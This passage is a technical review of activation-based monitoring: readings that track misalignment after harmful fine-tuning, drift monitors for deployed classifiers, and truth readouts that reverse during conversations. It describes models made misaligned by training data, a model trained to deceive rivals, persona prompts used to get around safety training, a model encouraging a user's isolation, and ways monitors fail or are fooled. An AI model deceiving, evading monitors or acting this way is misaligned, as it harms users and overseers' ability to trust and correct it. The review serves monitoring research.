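A short stretch of reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate experiment at 75% harmful data, the drop in aligned answers shrank from 20.9 points to 4.7 when the model could reason for up to 256 tokens, even though it usually hadn't finished reasoning by then. Replacing the reasoning with repeated dots or a repeated sentence reduced the drop from 22.9 points to about 15, though this difference is less certain. Reasoning may help because the training examples contained none, so fine-tuning mainly changed how the model answers directly. It may also bring back the effects of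 the original safety training. Reasoning also raises every model's score towards the top of the scale, but this can't explain why a 30-point drop disappeared. Kaplan found little sign of harmful intentions behind aligned answers. At 75% harmful data, only 6 of 349 replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer.

Kaplan describes the internal readings and behaviour as agreeing in Llama, but the agreement is looser than in Qwen. At 75% harmful data, the power-seeking reading had reached 94% of its full shift, while aligned answers had fallen by 18.6 points, 61% of their eventual 30.6-point drop. Only three shares of harmful data were tested in Llama, so it is hard to tell whether the reading consistently shifts ahead of behaviour.

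Very small amounts of harmful data are difficult for both kinds of measurement. Kaplan cites CANARY, Parekh's 2026 method for detecting harmful training data from a model's internal states. Parekh claims that harmful data leaves no visible trace in the outputs when it makes up less than 7.5% of the training data. At 7.5%, Kaplan's power-seeking reading had also barely moved (−1% of the full shift). The harmlessness reading had already moved by 23%, but Kaplan considers it the noisiest of the readings.

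Kaplan trained most versions only once and tested two fairly small models. Some comparisons with reasoning on also used different servers, which could shift results by up to 3 points. The main contrast is much larger, and the tests with reasoning off did not have this problem.

### Whether the drift causes the behaviour

Only the answers in the training data changed in Kaplan's experiment, so the harmful content must have caused both the internal shift and, with reasoning off, the worse behaviour. But the shift itself may not have caused the behaviour. Fine-tuning might move the activations along the power-seeking direction and separately change the answers through some other part of the network.

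Elcock and colleagues' results also don't show whether the separation affects behaviour. They added a penalty to supervised fine-tuning that discouraged changes in the model's next-token probabilities. In two of their models, raising the penalty from zero to its highest value cut the average change in behaviour from 4.7 to 2.3 points. In one of these, the separation ratio for refusal rose from 0.87 to 0.92 as the penalty increased. But the penalty acts directly on the outputs, so it should preserve behaviour whether or not the separation matters.

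Steering tests more directly whether a direction influences a model's outputs. To choose a layer, Nghiem and colleagues steered each original model along the seven directions and had another model judge whether the responses changed as intended. A direction with no effect would score about 0.5. LLaMA scored 0.69 and Gemma 0.63, but Mistral scored only 0.52, with an interval from 0.47 to 0.57. The monitor still made no errors on Mistral in the main test, so a direction can indicate misalignment accurately without strong evidence that it influences the outputs.

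Removing a direction from a model's activations is a better test. Nghiem and colleagues describe how Soligo and colleagues subtracted the mean activation of an original model from that of its misaligned, fine-tuned version. Removing the resulting direction suppressed the misalignment, which suggests that at least part of the drift in that model contributed to its behaviour. Kaplan also cites work by Galichin and colleagues (2026), who found that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly a model uses its existing features instead of creating new ones. If so, directions from the original model could remain useful for this test after fine-tuning.

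To test whether the shifts measured by a monitor like Nghiem and colleagues' help cause misalignment, one could take a dangerous checkpoint and subtract only its shifts along the seven trait directions, without changing the weights or any other movement. If misalignment fell much more than after subtracting a random movement of the same length, the shifts would be part of the cause. Applying the same subtraction to a matched benign fine-tune would show whether it also damages ordinary behaviour. With a model like Qwen3.5-9B, it would make sense to run the test with reasoning both on and off.

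## Monitoring a deployed model as its inputs change

To detect an input shift, such as the one caused by the hospital's new scanner, a monitor has to compare the activations of incoming inputs with activations saved before deployment. Rerunning the reference inputs can't reveal the shift because the deployed model's weights are fixed. The monitor usually makes this comparison without the correct answers, which may arrive months later or never.

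A typical monitor works in five steps:

1. Run undrifted inputs through the model and store the centroid and covariance matrix of each class.
2. Score each incoming input by its distance from the stored centroids.
3. Group incoming inputs into windows of, say, 1,000, and compare each window with the reference.
4. Set thresholds by repeating steps 2 and 3 on other undrifted inputs.
5. Decide in advance what an alarm will trigger.

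### Scoring a single input

The Mahalanobis distance, used earlier for the gap between two clusters, can also measure how unusual a single activation *h* is for a class with centroid *m* and covariance matrix *C*:

*d* = √[(*h* − *m*)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*h* − *m*)].

Whether a distance is large depends on the number of dimensions, *p*. The average of (*h* − *m*)(*h* − *m*)ᵀ over a class is *C*, so the average of *d*² is trace(*C*⁻¹*C*) = *p*. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, an ordinary input is about 64 from its own centroid. If the activations are normally distributed, *d*² has a standard deviation of √(2 × 4,096) ≈ 91. If an input lies 10 standard deviations from the centroid along one direction, its *d*² rises by only about 100, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. If every input in a window of 100 shifts this far, the change is easy to detect, because the average of *d*² over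 100 inputs has a standard deviation of only about 9.

Directions with almost no variance cause the opposite problem, since dividing by a tiny variance makes small movements look enormous. Shrinkage reduces this effect by mixing *C* with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

*C*′ = (1 − α)*C* + α(trace(*C*)/*p*)*I*.

Suppose a layer has two units with variances of 100 and 0.01. Shrinkage with α = 0.9 changes the variances to about 55 and 45, so a movement of 1 in the second unit falls from 10 standard deviations to 0.15. Shrinkage this strong makes the distance stable, but it discards most of the information about which directions normally vary.

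### Comparing a window with the reference

The Fréchet distance treats two groups of activations as normal distributions. If the reference has centroid *m* and covariance *C*, and the window has centroid *m*′ and covariance *C*′, the squared distance is

‖*m* − *m*′‖² + trace(*C* + *C*′ − 2(*CC*′)^½).

The first term measures how far the centroid moved, and the second measures the change in spread. In one dimension, the second term is the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the mean moves from 0 to 0.5 and the standard deviation grows from 1 to 1.2, the squared distance is 0.5² + 0.2² = 0.29.

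Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) doesn't assume that the distribution of activations has a particular shape. It uses a kernel *k*, a function that scores how similar two activations are. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) used *k*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖²/σ), with σ set to the median distance between points. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the reference, plus the average similarity within the window, minus twice the average similarity between the two. If all the reference activations are at 0, all the window's are at 1, and σ is 1, the squared MMD is 1 + 1 − 2*e*⁻¹ ≈ 1.26.

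Suppose half the reference activations are at −1 and half at 1, while those in the window follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The means and variances match, so the Fréchet distance is 0. The squared MMD, with σ = 2, is about 0.044, so MMD would detect the difference given a large enough window. But MMD requires comparing every pair of activations, whereas the Fréchet distance needs only the stored centroid and covariance.

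### When only the mix of classes changes

A window can look very different from the reference just because one class has become more common. Suppose two classes on a line have centroids at 2 and −2, each with a variance of 1. If half of the inputs belong to each class, the overall mean is 0. If the class at 2 grows to 80% of inputs, the mean becomes 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, although neither class has moved. The table compares this with a contraction like the one described earlier, where the mix stays the same but the centroids move to 1 and −1.

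| | Reference | 80/20 mix | Contraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall mean | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Overall variance | 5 | 3.56 | 2 |
| Squared Fréchet distance from reference | 0 | 1.56 | 0.68 |
| Accuracy with the boundary at 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 84.1% |

The harmless change produces more than twice the distance of the one that costs 13.6 points of accuracy.

Comparing each class separately largely avoids this false alarm. Without labels, the monitor has to group inputs by the class the model predicts. In the example, the centroids of the predicted groups move only from 2.02 to 2.05 and from −2.02 to −1.91. The second group moves more because misclassified inputs from the other class now make up a larger share of it. A change in the class mix can also matter, for example if a rare disease becomes common, so it makes sense to track the shares of the predicted classes as well.

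### Thresholds for each class

*Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection from Deep Learning Representations in Real-time* (Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues, 2024) introduces DriftLens, a monitor for classifiers. DriftLens calculates the squared Fréchet distance for the whole window and for each predicted class. A covariance matrix needs at least as many inputs as dimensions, so DriftLens first reduces the activations to the directions of greatest variance, usually 150 for the window and 75 for each class.

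DriftLens computes its reference from the training data and its thresholds from held-out data. To set a threshold, it draws 10,000 random windows from the held-out data, calculates their distances from the reference, discards the largest 1%, and uses the largest remaining distance. These windows are the same size as the ones it will monitor, because sampling error in the centroid and covariance inflates the distance more for small windows.

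At a 1% false alarm rate and one window an hour, a single threshold would give about seven false alarms in 30 days. With a threshold for each of ten classes and another for the overall distance, the number could reach 79. The true rate may be higher, because random windows vary less than real ones. For example, a hospital's scans from one night may be mostly emergencies. Calibrating on consecutive inputs from normal operation would account for this, provided that someone has checked those inputs for drift.

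Greco and colleagues tested DriftLens on 17 dataset-classifier pairs, covering text, images and speech. It detected drift better than four other methods in 15 of them and took at most 0.2 seconds per window. But in 13 of the 17, the drifted inputs belonged to a class, or part of a class, that was missing from the training data. For instance, one classifier was trained only on world news, business and sport, and then received articles about science and technology. It couldn't classify these correctly, so every detection was of a harmful shift. Such tests can't show how often a harmless shift would trigger an alarm.

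### A monitor for deepfake speech

In *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors*, Prokeš, Staněk and colleagues (2026) scored individual recordings instead of windows. They monitored four detectors that classify speech as genuine or fake, one for each pairing of two designs (AASIST and MHFA) with two training sets (ASVspoof 2019 and the newer ASVspoof 5).

For each detector, the monitor stored a centroid and covariance matrix for genuine training recordings and another pair for fake ones, using covariance shrinkage with α = 0.9. A recording counted as close to a class if its Mahalanobis distance was below the 95th percentile for that class's training recordings. The monitor accepted the detector's answer if the recording was close to exactly one class, and sent the recording for review if it was close to both (ambiguous) or neither (unfamiliar).

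The table shows the percentage of recordings that triggered an alert. The number in brackets is the detector's equal error rate, also in per cent, which is its error rate at the decision threshold where both kinds of mistake are equally common. None of the detectors had trained on In-the-Wild, a third collection.

| Detector and training data | ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 5 | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
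| AASIST, ASVspoof 2019 | 17.9 (0.13) | 23.2 (10.86) | 75.5 (6.96) |
| MHFA, ASVspoof 2019 | 21.0 (1.37) | 20.3 (17.47) | 58.3 (7.31) |
| AASIST, ASVspoof 5 | 99.7 (7.84) | 78.0 (3.60) | 90.7 (8.60) |
| MHFA, ASVspoof 5 | 95.1 (18.20) | 81.1 (4.36) | 79.5 (18.18) |

Even on test recordings from the collection they had trained on, the detectors triggered alerts for 17.9%, 21.0%, 78.0% and 81.1% of recordings. Prokeš and colleagues note that the test recordings have different speakers and speech synthesisers from the training recordings, and that ASVspoof 5 also varies the audio compression heavily. They set the thresholds on the same recordings they used to fit the centroids, so the thresholds couldn't account for these differences. Setting them on held-out speakers would probably have given fewer alerts.

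The alert rate was also a poor guide to a detector's performance. When the MHFA detector trained on ASVspoof 2019 moved to ASVspoof 5, its equal error rate rose from 1.37% to 17.47%, but its alert rate fell slightly. Shrinkage may be partly responsible, since without it the alert rate rose from 9.4% to 17.7% for this detector and from 28.1% to 49.3% for the corresponding AASIST detector.

Prokeš and colleagues put more weight on the share of fakes that the system accepts as genuine without review. For the MHFA detector trained on ASVspoof 5, this share fell from 61.72% to 0.02% on In-the-Wild. Sending a random 79.5% of the fakes for review would have left about 12.7%, so the monitor's selection was far better than chance. For the AASIST detector trained on ASVspoof 5, the share on ASVspoof 2019 fell from 59.43% to 0.15%, but the monitor sent 99.7% of those recordings for review. A random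 choice of that size would have done almost as well, leaving about 0.18%.

Some of the false acceptances also came from a badly placed decision threshold. The AASIST detector trained on ASVspoof 5 accepted 32.28% of that collection's fakes at the standard threshold of 0.5. A different threshold would have given an error rate of 3.6% on both fake and genuine speech, but finding it requires labels.

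### Whether distance predicts lost accuracy

Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, found that a classifier's accuracy tended to fall as the Fréchet distance between the test set and the training data grew. They made thousands of test sets by changing the backgrounds of labelled images and applying random combinations of transformations such as rotation and brightness changes. Since they knew the labels, they could calculate the classifier's accuracy on each set. The rank correlation between accuracy and distance was about −0.91, both for digits and for photographs.

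They then used these artificial sets to fit two predictors of accuracy, and tested them on five real collections. One predictor was a linear function of the distance alone. The other was a small neural network that also took the mean and a summary of the covariance as input.

| Test images | True accuracy | Predicted from distance | Predicted by the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 25.5% | 26.3% | 27.5% |
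| USPS (handwritten digits) | 64.1% | 50.1% | 64.1% |
| Pascal (photographs) | 86.1% | 83.9% | 87.8% |
| Caltech (photographs) | 93.4% | 79.8% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 88.8% | 83.2% | 91.8% |

Distance alone can mispredict accuracy, as it did for Caltech. Its photographs have plain backgrounds, which makes them easy to classify but very unlike the cluttered training images. The straight line therefore predicted that Caltech would have the lowest accuracy of the three photograph collections, when it actually had the highest. The neural network did better, perhaps because some of the artificial sets also combined a large distance with high accuracy.

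Five real collections are too few to establish how reliable either predictor is. Deng and Zheng also warn that their predictors would give an estimate even if the new images belonged to entirely different classes. *Label-Free Model Evaluation with Semi-Structured Dataset Representations* (2021) reports later tests of several such predictors on CIFAR-10 classifiers. The lowest typical error was 1.3 percentage points on artificially corrupted images, but above 7 points on a collection of real images. A predictor that works well on artificial shifts may therefore be much less accurate in deployment.

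Even among artificial shifts, accuracy can differ widely at nearly equal distances. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on images with various types of corruption, such as blur and noise. On two sets with almost identical Fréchet distances, 223.36 and 224.04, its accuracy was 61.06% and 46.99%. Similarly, MMD values of 87.63 and 88.35 corresponded to accuracies of 66.53% and 47.73%.

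Xie and colleagues proposed measuring how far apart the predicted classes are instead. If the model assigns *n*ⱼ inputs to class *j*, their centroid is *m*ⱼ, and the mean of all the inputs is *m*, their Dispersion Score for *k* classes is

log[Σⱼ *n*ⱼ‖*m*ⱼ − *m*‖² / (*k* − 1)].

In the two-class example, with 100 inputs, the score falls from 6.01 to 5.57 when the mix changes to 80/20, and to 4.91 after the contraction. Unlike the Fréchet distance, the score therefore ranks the contraction as the more serious change. However, the score still depends on the mix.

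Xie and colleagues fitted a straight line relating each score to the model's error and measured how much of the variation in error it explained (*R*²). On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, averaged over three networks, the Dispersion Score explained 97% and the Fréchet distance 87%. On three collections with natural shifts, such as from photographs to drawings, the Dispersion Score explained between 80% and 90% and the Fréchet distance between 4% and 62%, depending on the network and collection. The Dispersion Score doesn't require the training data and worked well with as few as 50 images, but it depends on the number of inputs, so windows must be the same size.

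The tightness of the clusters was almost unrelated to accuracy, possibly because corruption sometimes shrinks all the activations, which tightens the clusters but also brings their centroids together. Such shrinkage can also make the Dispersion Score misleading. If every activation in the two-class example halves, the score falls to 4.62, lower than after the contraction, but the boundary at 0 is as accurate as before. Dividing the distances between centroids by the spread within the predicted classes would correct for this.

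Deliberate attacks can make the score misleading. Xie and colleagues altered images slightly to fool the classifier. This moved the images' activations into the wrong clusters and pushed the clusters further apart, so the predicted classes looked better separated while accuracy fell. Under these attacks, the score predicted accuracy less well than all four other methods they tested.

### Separating harmful from harmless shifts

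Given enough inputs, statistical tests also detect shifts that don't matter. Rabanser and colleagues found two examples in standard image collections. One was COIL-100, which contains photographs of 100 objects from every side. The researchers trained a classifier on views from one half of the circle around each object and tested it on views from the other half. The statistical tests detected a clear shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not suffer. They also found a shift between the original training and test images of MNIST, a widely used set of handwritten digits. The sixes leaned slightly to the right in the training images, which made no practical difference.

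More recent detectors are designed to raise an alarm only for harmful shifts. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tests one called CALD on models that make predictions from tables of data. In a controlled experiment with two classes, one shift harmed the model by rotating the boundary between them, while another moved the inputs along the boundary without harming it. Both changed the model's activations by a similar amount. CALD's signal grew with the severity of the harmful shift. Small harmless shifts did not trigger it, but larger ones did.

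On real data, CALD raised no alarm for most of the harmless shifts, but it gave false alarms on two datasets for both models tested, and on three more for one of them. The study calls this the "realistic ceiling" for a monitor that uses activations but no labels.

Another approach is to train a second model to predict the first model's errors. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a method by Amoukou and colleagues (2024) that raises an alarm when these predicted errors increase. Predicted error measures harm more directly than distance does. But the second model also learned from old data, so a shift that makes the first model less accurate could also make the second unreliable.

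### Changes that the inputs cannot reveal

Some harmful changes leave the inputs unchanged. Suppose a model flags patients with high blood pressure, and new guidelines lower the threshold from 140 to 130. If 15% of patients have readings between these values, the model now gets all of them wrong, even though the patients, their activations and the model's predictions are the same as before.

No monitor that sees only inputs can detect such a change. The joint probability of an input *x* and its correct answer *y* is

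*P*(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*x*) *P*(*y* | *x*).

The new guidelines change *P*(*y* | *x*), the probability of each answer for a given input, but not *P*(*x*), the distribution of the inputs. Because the weights are fixed, the model's activations, predictions and confidence depend only on *x*, so any alarm calculated from them will go off equally often before and after the change. If an alarm has a false alarm rate of 1%, it will go off in 1% of windows after the change too. A larger window or a better distance measure can't help, because the monitor's data has the same distribution in both cases.

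The inputs and the correct answers often change together. For instance, a new kind of fraud may involve unusual transactions, which would let a monitor catch it indirectly. But the absence of an alert is only evidence that the inputs still look familiar, not that the model's answers are still right.

### What an alarm should trigger

When a fake-speech detector encounters a single unfamiliar recording, it can send the recording to a person. When an alarm covers a whole window of inputs, someone needs to find out what changed. DriftLens helps by grouping the window's activations with k-means and showing the inputs closest to each centroid. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones, then examined the inputs it rated most likely to be new.

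The next step is to label some of these inputs and check the model's accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues found that labelling 0.1% to 1% of the inputs was enough to approximate the model's accuracy well, which would be 10 to 100 labels for a window of 10,000. Labelling only the most unusual inputs finds errors efficiently, but it will probably underestimate overall accuracy, so a random sample is worth labelling too.

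If the model has become less accurate, Greco and colleagues recommend choosing a remedy based on how the inputs shifted over time. After a sudden and lasting shift, they suggest retraining or fine-tuning the model on the new data. For a shift that comes and goes, such as one caused by election news, they suggest training one model on both kinds of data or switching between two models. If the shift is gradual, the choice is between fine-tuning in small steps and waiting until the inputs settle. After any retraining, the monitor needs a new reference and new thresholds.

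A change in the correct answers may not trigger an alarm, so labelling a random sample on a regular schedule is also worthwhile. With 200 labels, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so a fall from 95% to 90% would usually be noticeable. But if each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 100 independent checks will almost certainly produce at least one.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses a sequential test, which limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period. It defines a shift as harmful only if the model's average error rises too far above its normal level. The title refers to prediction-powered inference, which combines many labels from another model with a few true ones. Suppose the error rate over 10,000 inputs is 8% when measured with the other model's labels. On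 200 of these inputs that a person has also labelled, the error rate is 7% with the other model's labels but 10% with the true ones. Adding this 3-point difference to the original 8% gives a corrected estimate of 11%.

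## How concept representations shift within a conversation

As the consciousness conversation with Gemma 3 showed, the text before a question can change a language model's activations for it while the weights stay the same. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) found that even a single helpful passage has an effect. For pairs of true and false completions, they subtracted the activation just before the false completion from the activation just before the true one, with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. In four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters, the two vectors were nearly at right angles in the early layers and closest in the middle layers. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned the vector further than passages that agreed with it. The average angle never reached zero, but angles can't be negative, so differences specific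 to individual statements don't cancel out in the average.

### Measuring separation at each turn

Lampinen and colleagues found much larger changes over whole conversations. They wrote yes/no questions, half of which had "yes" as the factual answer. At each turn (a user message and its reply), they added a question to two copies of the conversation, followed by "Yes" in one and "No" in the other. They recorded the activation at the answer token in each copy, so they could study even the answer the model wouldn't have given.

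They fitted a logistic regression to 90% of the general questions, which covered basic science and the model's identity, and used the rest to choose a layer. Most experiments used the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. If φ(*q*, *a*) is the readout's score for answer *a* to question *q*, the separation at a given turn is

margin = Σ [φ(*q*, factual answer) − φ(*q*, non-factual answer)],

summed over the questions. Suppose the factual answer to one question scores 3 and the non-factual answer −3, so the question adds 6 to the margin. If the scores later become −4 and −1, it adds −3. Both answers are now on the non-factual side, and their order has reversed. A change that lowers both scores equally leaves the margin alone, but it could set off a monitor with a fixed threshold. Lampinen and colleagues saw some of this shared lowering in one conversation, so it is worth recording the two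 scores separately.

### A reversal in three turns

In the shortest conversation, the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The scripted reply, in keeping with the game, is that it is not opposite day. The model's line in the second turn is that all the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica, and its line in the third is that the Earth is larger than the sun.

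Before the conversation, the readout cleanly separated factual from non-factual answers to held-out science questions. The separation shrank substantially after the first turn and reversed over the next two. An ethics direction derived from yes/no questions about right and wrong also reversed. Both results held in Qwen3 14B, with more noise.

One explanation is that the readout had learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is usually the factual one. To separate factuality from the expected answer, Lampinen and colleagues refitted the readout on general questions asked both with and without the opposite-day conversation, and used this version for the longer conversations.

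### What reversed and what stayed the same

They replayed two scripts that Gemma had not written. One was the consciousness conversation, taken from earlier published research. The other was about chakras (supposed centres of spiritual energy in the body), and in it the model's lines progress from describing the chakras' power to claiming to be a god. In both, the margin for questions on the topic went from positive to negative, while the margin for general questions changed little.

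The margins appear only in plots, but the paper lists how often the model itself answered correctly, in per cent:

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness | Chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Model identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

The model's answers thus reversed along with its activations. The chakras conversation also affected questions about the model's identity, presumably because the script has the model claim to be a god. Whether other content stays stable therefore depends on how distant it is from the topic of the conversation. The "factual" answers about consciousness are open to dispute, and Lampinen and colleagues included the chakras conversation partly because its answers should be less ambiguous.

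The reversal appeared in every layer where the readout worked, starting about a third of the way through the network. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. The result was similar when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma live instead of replaying a script.

An extra turn also partly undid the chakras reversal. In it, the user told the model that it was being evaluated and asked it to report any problems with its replies, and the scripted reply criticised those earlier replies. The margin for chakras questions moved back towards the factual side but stayed below chance. Unexpectedly, the margin for general questions shrank, although the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

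Steering could also have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. The researchers fitted another direction to the activations just before the answer, to predict whether the answer would be "Yes". With no conversation, adding this direction made "Yes" more likely for chakras questions. After the chakras conversation, it made "No" more likely. For the consciousness questions, the effect was similar with and without the conversation. Because this direction comes from a different token, the experiment doesn't show whether the factuality direction influences the model's answers.

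### Three ways to read a reversed direction

A reversal could mean that the model's own assessment of the facts has changed, that the model is playing a role, or that the direction tracked truth only in the contexts used to find it.

Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play as the explanation for these shifts. In one script, two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious, and the factuality readout swung back and forth with the side the model was playing. A lasting change of assessment would have persisted from one message to the next, and the recovery after the self-criticism also counts against one. Stories had much less effect than conversations. A story about a civilisation inside the sun barely moved the margin, and one about a conscious language model with the tested model's name moved it only somewhat more. But these tests can't rule out a temporary change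 of assessment, because an assessment that changed with each speaker would produce the same swings.

Role-play doesn't always reverse a truth readout. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Darwin. They scored false statements that each character would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light. System prompts and lists of up to 32 biographical questions and answers changed what the model said, but the statements' scores stayed close to those of other falsehoods that the character would have rejected. After fine-tuning on in-character answers, the model defended the characters' beliefs only 14% of the time when challenged.

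Sturgeon and colleagues placed the statements in the user's message, whereas Lampinen and colleagues used the model's own answers. This probably doesn't explain why their findings differ, since Sturgeon and colleagues' results were similar when they put the statements in the model's turn. A more likely explanation is that the biographical examples Sturgeon and colleagues used didn't argue for the beliefs under test, while the chakras conversation did.

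*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a direction can seem to represent truth without doing so. In a simple game, the prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally but reverse for a rival. With allies, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so a readout fitted only to these conversations gets the same labels whichever of the two it is meant to detect. If it has learned the expected answer, it will rank the true bit backwards in conversations with rivals, where the two are opposites.

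Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B to deceive rivals. A readout fitted to conversations with allies had a separation score of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A readout fitted to both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit was still available in them. However, that second readout may only have found a copy of the bit from the prompt, and it had about twice as many training examples.

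Lampinen and colleagues applied a similar remedy by fitting their readout on opposite-day examples as well, and the reversal still appeared. This makes it less likely that the readout detected only the answer the instructions demanded. It could still have detected the answer that best suited the conversation so far. This would match the results, since that answer is the factual one for general science questions and the non-factual one for questions about chakras. Neither kind of example used to fit the readout included a long conversation that argued for a falsehood.

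Better training examples can prevent some reversals. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) gave models personas such as a flat-earther and placed both true and false answers after the same persona prompt. In Llama 3.3 70B, readouts from earlier work scored between 0.325 and 0.901. The team's own readout, whose training data included yes/no questions with an instruction to answer incorrectly, much like opposite day, scored 0.976.

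These were single-turn tests about fairly clear facts, so it is unknown whether the readout would still work in something like the chakras conversation. The team may also have missed some misleading cues. On Gemma 4, one earlier readout scored almost perfectly on all three of their tests for such cues, but only 0.171 with the persona prompts.

A stronger test of whether the direction had lost its meaning would compare the old readout with a refitted one at the end of several conversations. The new readout would need to be fitted to general and topical questions together, because one fitted only to topical questions could succeed by reversing the old direction. If it worked on a new conversation, that would show that the activations still encode the factual distinction, but not that the model uses it. In Jayabahu's deceptive Gemma model, steering along the direction from the mixed readout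 made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

### The assistant axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measure the role directly. They had three models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and again as their ordinary selves. The assistant axis is the mean activation of the ordinary answers minus the mean over the roles. It is a concept direction, much like the persona vectors used to monitor fine-tuning. A reply's position on it shows how closely the model is keeping to its usual character.

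Lu and colleagues then had other language models act as users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models being studied stayed near the assistant end when they helped with coding or writing. They moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI.

The user's latest message strongly predicted the position of the next reply (*R*² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only weakly predicted how far the reply had moved from the previous one (*R*² of 0.10). This is roughly what one would expect if position depended only on the latest message and successive messages were similar. For example, if messages predict position with an *R*² of 0.65, and the predictions for successive messages have a correlation of 0.5, the *R*² for the change would be about 0.12. Some of the apparent gradual drift in the model may therefore come from the user's messages changing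 gradually.

Lu and colleagues tested whether position predicts harm by giving models a role and an unrelated question in the first turn, then a harmful request in the second. They paired each of 2,750 first turns with 440 requests. Models complied more often when their first reply was further from the assistant end, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Position therefore accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in compliance. Replies at the assistant end very rarely preceded harmful ones, but replies far from it were harder to interpret, because models playing demons complied more than models playing angels at about the same distance.

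This predicts a later reply, but the role instruction was still in the conversation and could have caused both the position and the compliance. *Representation Without Control* (2026) shows how misleading such a correlation can be. It tested whether language models bet differently after realized gains or losses than after unrealized ones. Across all prompts, bets were larger when the projection onto the direction for this distinction was larger. Within matched pairs of prompts, the correlation between the change in projection and the change in the bet was only 0.07. For the assistant axis, the equivalent test would compare several replies to the same role and question.

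Intervening on the axis gives better evidence that it matters. Activation capping sets a minimum position τ and changes an activation *h* only if it falls below this:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(*h* · *v* − τ, 0),

where *v* is the axis, scaled to length 1. If the position is 2 and the minimum is 5, the formula adds 3*v*. Applied to several layers at once, capping reduced harmful replies to prompts that use a persona to get around safety training by nearly 60%, without lowering performance on four tests of ability. It also changed the replies in individual conversations. In one, Qwen promised a troubled user exclusive companionship as the user withdrew from other people. With capping, it suggested contact with others.

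The axis doesn't capture every kind of persona drift. Coding kept the models close to the assistant end in Lu and colleagues' conversations, but *ContextEcho* (2026) found that some models' behaviour changed substantially during long coding sessions. The changes were mainly in the models' tone and how they described themselves, and compacting the earlier conversation did not reliably undo them. The findings need not conflict, because *ContextEcho* studied longer sessions and measured behaviour instead of activations.

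Models can also drift from the character their system prompt assigns. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues, who found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), they suggested that this happens because the system prompt receives less of the model's attention as the conversation grows. If attention were spread evenly, a 200-token prompt would get 20% of it in a 1,000-token conversation and 2% in a 10,000-token one.

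### Testing a readout over a conversation

Anyone who wants to use a readout in long conversations should test it there. One way is to copy the conversation after each turn, add a test question to the copy, record the activation and discard the copy, so that the test doesn't influence later turns. With 50 questions, two answers to each and 11 points from turn 0 to turn 10, this takes 1,100 runs. Some questions should be about the conversation's topic, because general questions alone would have missed the reversals in Gemma.

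Control conversations help separate the effect of length from that of content. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) used conversations made of empty confirmations, conversations on a related topic, and conversations that pushed the model towards the wrong answer. If a readout fails after the empty confirmations, length alone can break it. The test conversations also need to be as long as those in real use. The long-context tests in *Telling FIBS* (2026) range from about 5,500 to 190,000 tokens. In some of them, the model answers a question, analyses a long passage and then has to say whether its original answer was a lie.

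If the readout fails, researchers can refit it on activations from many turns and several kinds of conversation, including some in which the model defends falsehoods. They can also fit separate readouts for different contexts, if they can reliably recognise the context. Either way, they should hold out whole conversations for testing, since neighbouring turns share most of their text.

It makes sense to report results from both the old and refitted readouts, because refitting can itself produce an apparent reversal. With one of Jayabahu's prompts, an older readout and one refitted to conversations with allies were both perfect on allies, but on the same rival trials the older one scored 0.986 and the refitted one 0.080. In another test, where the model had to work out the bit for itself, an old readout fell to 0.282 and a refitted one reached 1.000.

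Researchers should also report the turn, the length of the preceding text and the token at which they took each measurement, because an average over a conversation can hide a reversal. If the margin alternates between 4 and −4 as a model generates arguments for each side of a question in turn, the average is zero, even though the readout separates the answers strongly at every turn.
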